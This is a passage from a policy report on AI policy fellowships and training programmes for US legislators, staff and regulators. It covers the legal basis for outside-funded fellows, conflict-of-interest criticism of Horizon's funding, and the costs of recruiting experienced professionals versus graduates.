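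TechCongress, the older programme for technologists, focuses more on government. Its January 2025 class had 14 congressional fellows, eight in members' personal offices and six on committees, according to TechCongress' *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2025). Another six, called "AI security fellows", went to executive agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and mostly takes people with doctorates. Scientific societies fund many of its congressional fellows.

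Stanford's programme is much shorter. According to Stanford HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024), it gives students who have taken technical courses some policy training, then places them in Washington for ten weeks in the summer. It had 12 fellows in 2024. Ten weeks is long enough for fellows to find out whether they like the work, but an office that needs someone to follow a bill for a whole session will want a longer commitment.

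### Which law allows outside pay

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 does not appear to let nonprofits pay fellows in congressional members' offices or committees, although press accounts usually credit that law alone with making AI policy fellowships possible. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico's 2023 investigation, said the act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in the executive branch. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, and the Washington Examiner in 2025 repeated this.

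The IPA allows temporary assignments to a "Federal agency". The U.S. Code's definition of that term covers executive agencies, military departments, courts and several bodies that serve Congress, including the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or committees. OPM, the government's human resources agency, may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office bears little resemblance to the Congressional Budget Office. The House and Senate already admit fellows paid by outside organizations under separate ethics rules.

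| Where the fellow works | What permits outside pay | Who has to report it | Main limit on the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | An IPA assignment | The parties sign a written agreement, which the agency keeps | No part in matters where the fellow or an organisation connected with the fellow has a financial interest |
| House | An exception for educational programmes | Nobody has to report the amount or source | No duties that benefit the sponsor |
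| Senate | A similar exception | The supervisor reports the source and amount | No work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that pays |

The outside employer in an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment can be a state, local or tribal government, a university or a federally funded research centre. A nonprofit also qualifies if one of its main functions is to provide services such as research, advice or education to governments or universities. The federal agency certifies the nonprofit, and other agencies can accept that certification. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006), which contains the federal regulations, allows assignments of up to two years, plus two more if the parties agree. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost.

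The assignment ends automatically if the fellow stops working for the outside employer. If a nonprofit ran out of money halfway through the year, its fellows would lose their government posts as well as their pay.

Before the assignment starts, the employee must have worked for the outside employer for at least 90 days in a career position, which looks awkward for a programme that recruits outsiders. Horizon's fellows keep their old jobs during training, and Horizon starts paying their salaries when the placement begins. Horizon does not explain in its published schedule how a fellow bound for an agency would meet the 90-day rule. Anyone copying the model should get an answer from the agency's lawyers before making offers.

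These regulations do not seem to have changed in 2025 or 2026, as the latest amendment listed in them in June 2026 was from 2012. But the temptation to use these assignments has probably grown, because the hiring restrictions of 2025 made ordinary appointments harder. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* warns that assignments meant to get round limits on staff numbers go against the spirit of the programme.

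The larger change is that the US government has started its own fellowship, the US Tech Force. Euronews reported in December 2025 that the program aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists for terms of one or two years, starting with a pilot in spring 2026. Most would be early in their careers, but private companies could also lend experienced staff to train and mentor them. An engineer on leave from an AI company has a more obvious conflict of interest than most charity-funded fellows, so the Tech Force will need clear rules about what these mentors may work on.

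House members may not accept private money to run their offices, and since 1977 the House has treated free labour as private money. Fellowships are an exception, provided they mainly educate the fellow and do not give special interests an undue advantage. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) gives the example of a scientist whose employer, a pharmaceutical company, keeps paying her while she spends a year working for the Science Committee, which may accept her help if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. Members can choose their fellows but may not raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own offices.

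The House Ethics Committee acknowledges that it technically cannot enforce House rules against fellows whom the House does not pay, because they are not House employees. It recommends that offices ask these fellows to agree to behave creditably. The committee can act against the member a fellow works for. In the mid-1990s it found that one member's arrangement with a volunteer "informal advisor" broke its guidelines because it was not part of a clearly defined educational programme. Fellows may not carry business cards that suggest the House employs them.

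The Senate requires more paperwork. Supervisors must report on anyone who works in a Senate office for more than four weeks on outside pay (Senate Ethics Committee, *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services*, 2025). Offices file the form when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves (Senate Ethics Committee, *Guide for Administrators*, 2021). Senate rules also treat these fellows as employees under the code of conduct (US Senate, *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*).

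The House has no equivalent of the Senate's rule on disclosing pay, as the Project On Government Oversight's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* points out. Both chambers leave most enforcement to the office that benefits from the free help. In the Senate, for instance, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*.

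### What fellows do all day

Fellows recruited for AI expertise rarely work only on AI. In TechCongress's January 2025 class, eight of the 14 congressional fellows worked on AI, and all eight also worked on other issues. Dhruv Kathuria, an engineer in the office of Representative Jan Schakowsky, covered consumer privacy, data security, self-driving cars, digital trade and AI in healthcare. Committee fellows tend to have narrower portfolios. Akash Wasil, for example, covered AI, semiconductors and export controls for the House select committee on China.

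The best account of how a fellow can influence a bill comes from Stanford's programme. In 2024 Allison Jia, a computer science student, joined the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee while it was finishing the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill on how federal agencies buy and use AI. The team consulted more than 100 companies, civil society groups and agencies. When Jia disagreed with a definition in the bill, she researched it and presented her evidence, and her colleagues changed the text where she thought it necessary. A Stanford fellow from the year before had helped organise a hearing that contributed to the bill.

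This is Jia's own account, published by the university that sent her, so it may be biased in the programme's favour. But her manager, a lawyer for the committee, also said that the committee took full advantage of its Stanford fellows. Apparently a student can change a bill in ten weeks, at least on technical points where nobody else involved has a strong view.

Agency fellows may have more responsibility. At the government's AI testing centre, one TechCongress fellow, Ben Edelman, led the team working on the security of AI agents, and another, Peter Cihon, led industry partnerships and standards. OPM allows fellows on IPA assignments to lead projects, assign work and set deadlines, but not to rate or discipline federal staff.

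Some of the work has little to do with legislation. Julia Lin, a Stanford fellow at the health department, worked on getting benefits to people in a financial crisis and helped her manager propose an AI learning lab for federal agencies. A fellow who hopes to work on catastrophic AI risk should ask a prospective host for a list of the last fellow's assignments.

### Turning a fellowship into a job

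Most of Horizon's alumni stay in policy or government, but how they do so depends on where they were placed. A congressional office can hire a fellow as soon as it has the money and a vacancy, as the Senate Commerce Committee did with its Horizon fellow. The obstacle in Congress is usually pay or the shortage of committee posts.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets fellows work in an agency, can also make it harder for them to stay. The Office of Personnel Management tells agencies not to offer permanent appointments to people on IPA assignments and says the assignments are not meant to help people change careers, which is the purpose of a programme like Horizon's. A fellow can presumably still compete for an advertised vacancy, with the advantage of knowing the office. The Washington Examiner reported that a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security was offered further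 government work.

Federal hiring took more than three months on average in 2024, so a fellow in an agency should start applying at least six months before their funding ends, or about halfway through a one-year term. A second term gives more time, but the host has to agree to it. Before accepting a placement, a fellow can reasonably ask whether the office expects to have a vacancy, who would have to approve the hire, and what happened to previous fellows.

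### The conflict-of-interest charge

Horizon's critics charge that a donor with strong views on AI and financial ties to AI companies pays the salaries of people who help write AI policy. The evidence is stronger for some parts of this charge than for others.

Politico found a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity in each of the offices of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied mainly on these three senators for AI legislation in 2023. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal. Photographs showed two of the fellows at a closed forum where senators met technology executives. Open Philanthropy's website said that fellows would help to draft legislation and educate members.

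Politico also documented Open Philanthropy's financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and a senior Open Philanthropy staff member sat on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz said that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy. That addresses the suspicion of personal greed, but if Anthropic succeeds, his charities would still have more to spend on causes that include AI policy.

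The next step in the argument, that licensing AI developers would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, is weaker. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to hold a licence to develop advanced AI. Deborah Raji of Berkeley argued that only a few firms could cope with licensing, so it would entrench those two. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden the largest companies most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The scheme's details were still open in 2023, so nobody could know who would gain from it, and Raji's prediction was no more than plausible.

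Politico did not show that a Horizon fellow had pushed for licensing. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the plan, and Young's office said its fellow mostly worked on biotechnology. The clearest example of someone promoting licensing was Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, who said in an email that he had shared a detailed proposal with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, though it said its rules prevent funders from influencing its work. The email is relevant to Open Philanthropy's wider influence in Washington, but Alstott was not a Horizon fellow, and the proposal is little evidence of what Horizon's fellows did.

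Tim Stretton of POGO argued that fellows should not work on any issue in which their funder has a specific policy interest, and should not draft bills or advise legislators where the funder might gain. His argument does not require proof of influence. David Skaggs, the former congressman, compared the arrangement to a foundation with money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Any supporter of Horizon who would want to know about that foundation's donors has reason to want the same information about Horizon's.

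In 2025, the Washington Examiner applied the argument to export controls on advanced chips. It found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mentioned the subject. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other, at the Bureau of Industry and Security, had studied whether such controls could reduce combined AI and biological risks.

The Examiner also looked at Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence act. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape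 the GAIN AI Act.

The Examiner showed that the fellows worked on subjects many effective altruists care about, and that one was in a senator's office around the time of a relevant bill. It did not show who wrote the bill or whether Banks would have acted differently without the fellow. National security hawks support chip controls for their own reasons, as the article pointed out.

The subjects fellows work on are, by themselves, poor evidence of a donor's influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export control system, so its fellows would be expected to work on export controls. TechCongress, a separate programme, also had a fellow handling export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025, as well as Wasil on the China committee. Some donors may support both programmes, which would weaken the comparison, but the simplest explanation is that offices give fellows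 the work they already have.

The Banks case would be easier to judge if it were clear what Banks had said about chip exports before the fellow arrived and who wrote the first draft of the bill. If Banks had favoured tighter controls for years, the fellow probably supplied technical help for a decision already made. If the idea first appeared in the fellow's memo, the critics would have their first good example.

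### Horizon's reply, and the older fellowships

Horizon told the Examiner, much as it had said in 2023, that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation directs each fellow's work. This is a good answer to the claim that Horizon gives its fellows orders, for which nobody has produced evidence, but a weaker one to the worry about judgement. Jia worked under a committee lawyer's direction and still changed the wording of a bill. An office takes a fellow because it lacks expertise, so its staff may be able to direct the fellow's work without being able to assess the advice. Selection also matters, because a programme that chose people for their views would not need to instruct them afterwards.

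Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups also pay for congressional fellows. The comparison with companies that lend employees to Congress helps Horizon, because those companies have a plain interest and their employees may go back to them with new contacts. Horizon's fellows have no such employer waiting for them, although some have worked for AI companies and might return. However, it is fairly easy to keep a drug company's scientist away from drug pricing, and much harder to say what an AI fellow should avoid if the donor cares about AI policy in general.

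Scientific societies have a similar difficulty. A physics society that pays for a congressional fellow has an interest in the budget for physics research, and Stretton's rule, taken literally, would keep a physicist from working on the subject they understand best. Congress has accepted this conflict of interest for decades, probably because everyone knows what a physics society wants and most members of both parties regard it as harmless. Horizon's donors want something more contested, and it takes some effort to find out who they are.

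Congress's written rules fit Horizon badly because they were mostly made with companies in mind. The Senate's restriction, as quoted in POGO's *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, covers issues related to the interest of "the individual company or industry" that provides the funding, and a charitable foundation is neither. The House rule is broader because it forbids duties that benefit the sponsor even indirectly, but it is not obvious that a charity benefits when Congress passes a law its donors like. For agencies, the conflict-of-interest statute covers financial interests, so it would apply to a fellow's OpenAI shares but probably not to a donor's strong policy views.

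### Safeguards that both sides could accept

Horizon and its critics share some goals. Horizon wants offices to trust its fellows, and critics want to be able to see who is paying for the advice. The four safeguards below don't require agreement about how dangerous AI is.

**Disclosure** is the cheapest remedy. The Senate asks on a form who pays the fellow, and the natural answer is "Horizon", which leaves out the donors who fund Horizon. The House does not ask. A programme could publish its donors and the size of their gifts each year, and host offices could list each fellow's sponsor and subjects on their websites. A lobbyist or constituent who met the fellow could then find out who funds the fellow and what the fellow works on. The programme might lose some donors who insist on anonymity, but a body that places people in Congress can afford to do without their money.

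**Recusal** means keeping a fellow away from particular decisions. Stretton's broad version would stop an AI fellow whose donor is interested in AI from working on AI, which would leave little reason to hire one. A narrower rule could cover financial ties. Fellows would tell the host about shares, recent employers and any promised job, and would stay out of matters that could noticeably affect those companies. A fellow who still held OpenAI shares could explain to a senator how models work but could not draft a licensing bill. The host could apply the same rule to a large donor's known investments. This rule would not address a donor's opinions, so it needs disclosure alongside it.

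A programme with several funders can more easily refuse a donor's demands. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings for 2022 to 2024 show that 39 per cent of the grants to Horizon came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The couple's share rises to 86 per cent if they also gave all the money that reached Horizon through two pass-through organisations. The true share is probably between these figures, and Horizon could publish it.

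Losing a donor that provides even 39 per cent of its funding would force Horizon to shrink. A programme might aim to keep any donor below a quarter of its budget and hold enough in reserve to pay every current fellow to the end of the term. Its donors should also have different opinions about AI, because donors who agree are not much of a check on one another.

Host control works best when the host can check what fellows tell it. A supervisor could ask for the strongest opposing evidence in every memo that recommends a vote or a change to a bill, and have someone outside the fellow's circle read the important memos. Congress's research and audit staff could do some of this work. The office should also keep a record of which drafts the fellow wrote. If Banks's office had been able to produce such a record, it could have quickly answered the question about the GAIN AI Act.

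An office can avoid the problem of outside donors by paying for its own expert. Representative Moran appears to be doing this, and no other House member appears to have done so yet. He is recruiting an AI fellow to his personal staff who, Irwin reported, will work alongside the legislative aide already responsible for AI.

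## Recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals

Unlike Representative Moran's office, an agency that needs someone to take charge of AI policy immediately may have nobody to guide a newcomer. It may do better to hire a person who already knows government and can learn the technology.

Much of what experienced professionals know is hard to learn from a course. The Commerce Department writes the rules on chip exports, for example, but other departments also have a say. Someone who has worked on such rules knows which office is likely to object, how late an objection can still change the draft, and what the lawyers will want to see. Former officials also have standing. The Pentagon will probably listen to a retired colonel who says a plan won't work, but may not listen to a recent graduate who raises the same objection.

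Some also have a security clearance. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, notes that several of the fellowship's potential host offices require one, and that a previous clearance greatly shortens the wait to start.

Practising lawyers can tell whether an agency has any power to punish a company that ignores a reporting duty. They can also draft a definition of "frontier model" that will survive a court challenge.

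Most of these professionals lack current knowledge of AI, and what they learned two years ago is probably out of date. They may also assume that AI resembles the last problem they worked on. For example, a former arms inspector might look for objects to count, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

Many of these professionals may already be interested in the risks of AI. In one survey, dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more (DiMolfetta 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*). Nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. Worried officials may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is weak evidence about officials in general. But it suggests that recruiters could find candidates inside the security agencies.

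### What puts them off

Pay is an obvious deterrent. IAPS, a think tank whose main research fellowship also takes newcomers, offered senior fellows $22,000 and other fellows $15,000 for twelve weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Mansoura University's *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2026*. The senior rate works out to about $95,000 a year, a large cut for a senior official or law firm partner, and the money stops after three months. IAPS gives fellows further help with a career change only in select cases.

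Loss of rank may bother people just as much. The 2026 IAPS class included both a second-year undergraduate and Yvette Bourcicot, who had led teams writing personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. Fellows get weekly one-to-one coaching on career development, project management and productivity, according to Opportunities for Africans. Some former commanders would find this coaching useful, but others would find it hard to accept.

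The technical material is probably less of an obstacle than it looks. A former official needs to read a test result and ask what the test left out, but doesn't need to build a model. An experienced negotiator or trial lawyer already does something similar with other people's evidence.

The field can also seem closed to outsiders. Many people in it are young and have passed through the same few programmes. Even some of IAPS's senior fellows had taken part in other programmes first. Calvin Duff, for example, had been a British diplomat for ten years and had just finished a GovAI fellowship. Newcomers who don't know the vocabulary or the people may conclude that the field has no place for them.

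People also worry about ethics rules for former officials, sometimes more than they should. 18 U.S.C. § 207 permanently bars former executive branch employees from lobbying the government for someone else on a particular contract, licence or case that they worked on. Senior officials also face a one-year ban on asking their old department for official action on behalf of others. Under these bans, former officials can generally still publish research, advise colleagues behind the scenes or take another government job.

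The one-year ban does not apply to people speaking on behalf of a university that employs them. A former senior official who joined CSET, which is part of Georgetown, could therefore press a proposal on their old department sooner than if they had joined an independent think tank. Officials should get written advice from their ethics office before they leave, and lawyers also have to check their duties to former clients.

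Serving officials' employers may forbid them from accepting outside payments. The Foundation for American Innovation makes its fellows responsible for checking with their ethics office before they accept its $1,500 stipend.

### Programmes for experienced recruits

Some programmes let people keep their jobs. Horizon, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security (a defence and foreign policy think tank) run the AI Policy Leadership Network for senior policymakers. Its dinners, expert sessions and visits to AI companies take little time, and members keep their rank and pay. Its results are hard to measure because a successful member might make a better decision about AI in the same job, which a count of new jobs would not capture.

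GovAI's 12-week U.S. AI Policy Program also runs part time. It calls itself bipartisan and takes "policy professionals across government and think tanks".

IAPS's senior fellowship requires more time. Its fellows usually write policy memos or reports, and they also brief policymakers. Eight of the ten senior fellows in 2026 had worked in defence, national security or diplomacy, judging by the biographies IAPS published.

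Bourcicot is an Air Force veteran and a lawyer. Early in her career she co-wrote the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and represented the United States in weapons negotiations at the United Nations. She later worked on civil rights and platform rules at Facebook, Airbnb and Match Group, and served as a deputy to the assistant secretary responsible for Army personnel.

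Kristina Kempkey has more than 20 years' experience in national security and foreign policy, at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and USAID, the foreign aid agency. She has since researched AI-enabled bioterrorism and the use of AI by non-state groups. She now directs the emerging technology centre at the Irregular Warfare Initiative.

Michelle Parker, a former career diplomat, led USAID's digital strategy across a $42 billion portfolio. She is now the first director of AI at NetHope, which helps more than 60 humanitarian organisations adopt AI.

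All three had worked on AI or digital policy before they joined, and so had most of the other senior fellows. IAPS seems mostly to help people who have already begun to move into the field. That makes the fellowship a safer investment, but it also means some fellows would have continued without it.

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) offers lawyers a more direct route. LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* invites practising lawyers to apply, even if they have no experience in AI law. The American and European tracks generally require legal training in those jurisdictions. A third track, Legal Frontiers, also takes economists, computer scientists and others who can explain how their research would improve the law.

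Fellows in Washington get $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 if they move there. Over the ten weeks given in LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship*, a fellow who moves would get $30,000. LawAI may pay more to people with exceptional experience. A lawyer at a large firm would still lose money, but could perhaps fit the fellowship into a leave of absence.

Former summer fellows have gone to the Commerce Department, the British government's AI institute, the EU's AI Office, AI companies and think tanks, according to Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Winter Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*. The list has no numbers and doesn't separate practising lawyers from students, so an experienced lawyer can't use it to estimate their chances.

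Horizon now offers experienced people salaries closer to their old ones. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes a fellowship that places people directly in executive branch offices for a year. Ordinary fellows, with perhaps two to six years' experience, get $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows, a new role, typically have 10 to 15 years' experience or more and will typically lead workstreams and advise senior decision-makers. Their salaries start at $250,000, well above the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. A senior fellow may therefore earn more than the official who supervises them, and would probably have to take a pay cut to stay in government.

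| Programme | Length and workload | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | 8 weeks, 2 to 4 hours a week | $1,500 |
| IAPS senior fellowship, 2026 | 12 weeks, full time | $22,000 |
| LawAI, American track | 10 weeks in 2026, full time | $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving |
| LawAI, European track | 10 weeks in 2026, full time | £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for moving |
| Horizon senior fellowship, 2027 | 1 year, renewable once | From $190,000 a year, plus $17,000 for benefits |
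| AI Rapid Response, senior fellows | 1 year, full time | From $250,000, plus a benefits stipend |

Horizon's first senior fellows start in summer 2027, when most Rapid Response fellows will still be in their first year, so nobody knows yet how many fellows will stay in government.

The federal cuts of 2025 made recruits easier to find. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* describes how the cuts removed technical staff who had spent years modernising agencies, and closed 18F, a small federal digital services unit. Harvard's Kennedy School offers some displaced public servants $100,000 scholarships for a year of study. One fellow, David Gleaton, had spent more than 20 years in federal technology jobs. He told The Harvard Crimson (*Harvard Kennedy School American Service Fellows Praise Opportunity Amid Federal Layoffs*, 2026) that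 he wanted to work out what his role as a public servant should be. The programme isn't specifically about AI, but its fellows are an obvious group for AI programmes to approach.

### Competition from companies and auditors

AI companies can use the same skills and usually pay more. The federal chief information officer, Greg Barbaccia, went back to the software company Palantir in 2026, after thousands of technologists had left government (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, left after 15 years in federal service and took the same title at the company GroundVue (GovCIO Media, *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*).

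Others stay in policy. Mark Beall, formerly AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, now leads the AI Policy Network's work with Congress and the executive branch, according to his Federation of American Scientists biography.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* studied 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. This suggests that a candidate's earlier career may predict their next move better than a recent AI title does. The study is small, and chief AI officers mainly manage their own agency's use of AI, so the pattern may not hold for people who write rules for AI companies.

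Demand for experienced professionals may be about to rise. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to set up an internal team and bring in an outside auditor by 31 December to check that its models are safe. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, adds that they promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Much of this work suits a former inspector, or a lawyer who knows how to compare a company's conduct with a written standard.

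If each company hired a separate auditor, and every company and auditor added five people with government or legal experience, they would need 60 people in total, six times the number of senior fellows in IAPS's 2026 class. These figures are invented and may be much too high, because some of the companies already have large safety teams and could share an auditor. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no set date to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and leave most of the hiring until later.

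A funder who wants to reduce catastrophic AI risk might count a good auditor as a success, but one who wants government to have its own experts would count that auditor as a loss, particularly if the auditor's income depends on the company being audited.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, objects to these moves more generally. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that companies hire former officials to help get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The group also keeps a list of these officials, which Beaty (2026) introduces in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*. Hiring a former official doesn't prove that a company received favours, but companies presumably value these people's contacts as well as their knowledge. A programme that retrains former officials could reasonably report how many later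 work for AI companies.

Fellowships are unlikely to outbid other employers for experienced professionals, but they can offer a post with real authority and a start date early enough that good candidates don't take another job first. Government's own recruitment has been slow. Defense One (2026) reported that the US Tech Force, which aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, had brought in only ten people by late May 2026, more than five months after its launch.

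### One former official or two graduates

At Horizon's 2027 rates, pay, stipends and relocation come to at least $213,000 for a senior fellow's first year, and to $101,000 for a junior fellow whose first six-month term is renewed. A funder can pay for one former official or two graduates with about the same money. These figures exclude training and staff time.

Suppose the former official has an influential post from the first day, while junior fellows start at think tanks and half of them reach a similar post after three years. That is about as fast as strong performers rise in Congress. The comparison includes only years spent in an influential post.

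On average, then, one of the two graduates is influential from the fourth year onwards. The former official has a three-year lead and keeps it while both the official and that graduate stay in their posts. If the official retires after 15 years, the graduates' total years of influence pass the official's after year 18. If the official leaves for an AI company after two years, the graduates pull ahead after year five. If both graduates reach influential posts, they pull ahead after year six, even if the official never leaves.

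The model counts nothing from the graduates' first three years, when they may do useful research. It also assumes that the official learns enough about AI to give good advice straight away, which could overstate the official's contribution by just as much.

A funder who expects the most important decisions about AI in 2027 or 2028 should choose the official, because even the six-year case comes too late. The official also suits work that involves classified material or getting several departments to agree. Graduates make more sense for a funder with a longer horizon, and for posts that are mostly technical analysis and drafting. They are also better if the available officials seem likely to leave for industry, or are already moving into AI policy and don't need the money.

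A funder may not need to pay a salary for an official who already has the right job. The Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship takes 16 to 32 hours, plus a weekend retreat. Even if meals, speakers and the retreat brought the cost to $10,000 a person, a funder could teach about 20 officials for the cost of one senior fellow.

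## Teaching AI to sitting legislators, their staff and regulators

Teaching officials who already have the right job costs much less than placing a fellow beside them, but they have little time. A committee aide who can't leave for a three-month fellowship may be able to spare three days in August, when Congress is usually away, and a legislator may have only an hour. The teacher therefore has to guess which few points will matter when a bill comes up. Aides also change jobs often, so an office can lose most of its knowledge of AI when one person leaves.

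Officials' power also attracts teachers who want to influence a vote. A company that briefs a committee lawyer may hope to affect a bill within a month, whereas a donor who funds fellows may wait years for one of them to gain influence.

### Three days at Stanford

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, brings congressional staff to its campus every year for a course on AI and pays for their flights, lodging and meals. HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026) invites applications from mid-level and senior staff of both chambers but excludes fellows, because the course is for permanent staff.

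Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions for August 2026, with about fifteen and a half hours of teaching, less than half the length of BlueDot's governance course. The first day covered data, chips, safety and governance. Later sessions, mostly an hour each, covered health, schools, robotics, energy, national security, law and AI agents. This breadth suits aides who handle a dozen subjects, but an hour on safety is only enough for them to learn what questions to ask.

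The booklet has biographies of at least 23 participants, some of whom had experience in AI policy. Will Burns, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, had helped draft the final report of the House's bipartisan AI task force. Charlie Mlcek had been an AI policy fellow at the House Energy and Commerce Committee before joining Representative Bob Latta's staff. About half the participants had already worked in another congressional office, so when staff leave one office, some of their knowledge probably moves to another.

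The boot camp is small. LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* counted 24 participants in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, using travel disclosures. At 27 a year, Stanford would need about 20 years to teach one person from each of the 535 members' offices, so it matters whom participants talk to afterwards. One of the 2026 group, Zach Vega of the Senate Republican Policy Committee, publishes weekly updates for other Senate staff. Through them, he could pass on what he learns to far more people than most participants could.

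Senate aides have a particular reason to want practical demonstrations. McDaniel (2026) reported in September, in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate about regulation. An aide may have to advise a senator on AI agents without ever having used one at work. An hour watching an agent attempt a task and make mistakes might teach that aide more than another lecture.

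### Caucuses, task forces and training for civil servants

A congressional caucus, a voluntary group of legislators with a shared interest, can't advance a bill as a committee can, but it can arrange briefings quickly. In November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with 26 other founding members. Seven of those 26 were Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

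When a serious AI incident occurs, the caucus plans to call in developers, independent experts and government officials to brief members and staff. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) gives the July break-in at Hugging Face as an example of why Congress needs these briefings. The timing should help, since slides by Rutgers (2026) on state AI policy list timeliness, relevance, credibility and authority among the qualities that make officials more likely to consider research. But early accounts of an incident can be wrong, and the company involved may hold most of the evidence.

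The caucus could be most useful to members outside the committees that handle AI bills, because it promises them a way to contribute. But it plans to write and endorse safety legislation, so its briefings will come from people who have already decided that Congress should act. Members who doubt that are less likely to join and may want briefings from someone else. The caucus began about six weeks before the end of the current Congress, so it will do nearly all of its work in the next one.

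State legislatures often use task forces, in which lawmakers and outside experts meet for months and write a report. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined 18 reports from state AI committees. Task force members have to do more than people taking a course, because they must agree on a text that others can check and quote. Legislators can also use a task force to put off a decision.

State lawmakers seem to have been more receptive to experts a few years ago. *How New Issues Become Polarized* reports that deferring to nonpartisan experts helped lawmakers compromise on AI between 2017 and 2022. Lobbying later became better coordinated, and the parties' positions diverged. An expert who addresses a state committee today probably competes with several well-prepared lobbyists.

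The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) trains state lawmakers and their staff. According to slides from one of its talks (NCSL, 2025), it also does nonpartisan research and represents the states on Capitol Hill. Representing the states gives it an interest in protecting their power to pass AI laws, whatever those laws say. A legislator can reasonably rely on NCSL for a list of current bills, but should also hear from others on whether federal law should override state AI laws.

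The AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide AI training to federal employees, mainly those who buy and manage technology, and to update it at least every two years. The office must have a way to measure participation and collect feedback, but the act doesn't require it to test what people learned. Buyers need this training because an agency has little leverage over a vendor after signing a contract. The training is less useful to officials who write rules for AI companies.

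Some Asian governments teach AI through permanent institutions that train civil servants in many subjects. Singapore uses its Civil Service College, and India offers AI courses on iGOT Karmayogi, an online platform for officials. A permanent college can bring the same people back when the technology changes, which is hard to do with a one-off event. Poorer countries may have to bring in teaching from abroad. Okolo and Raji (2026) point out in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that many leading AI degree programmes are in the United States and Britain, and that many universities elsewhere lack specialised staff and up-to-date curricula. An official who learns from a foreign company's course may also pick up the company's view of what needs regulating.

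### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment used to teach members of Congress about technology. When a committee asked about a technology, the office's staff studied it with the help of outside experts and wrote a report that usually set out several options without recommending one. The office had a bipartisan board, which made its work harder for either party to dismiss.

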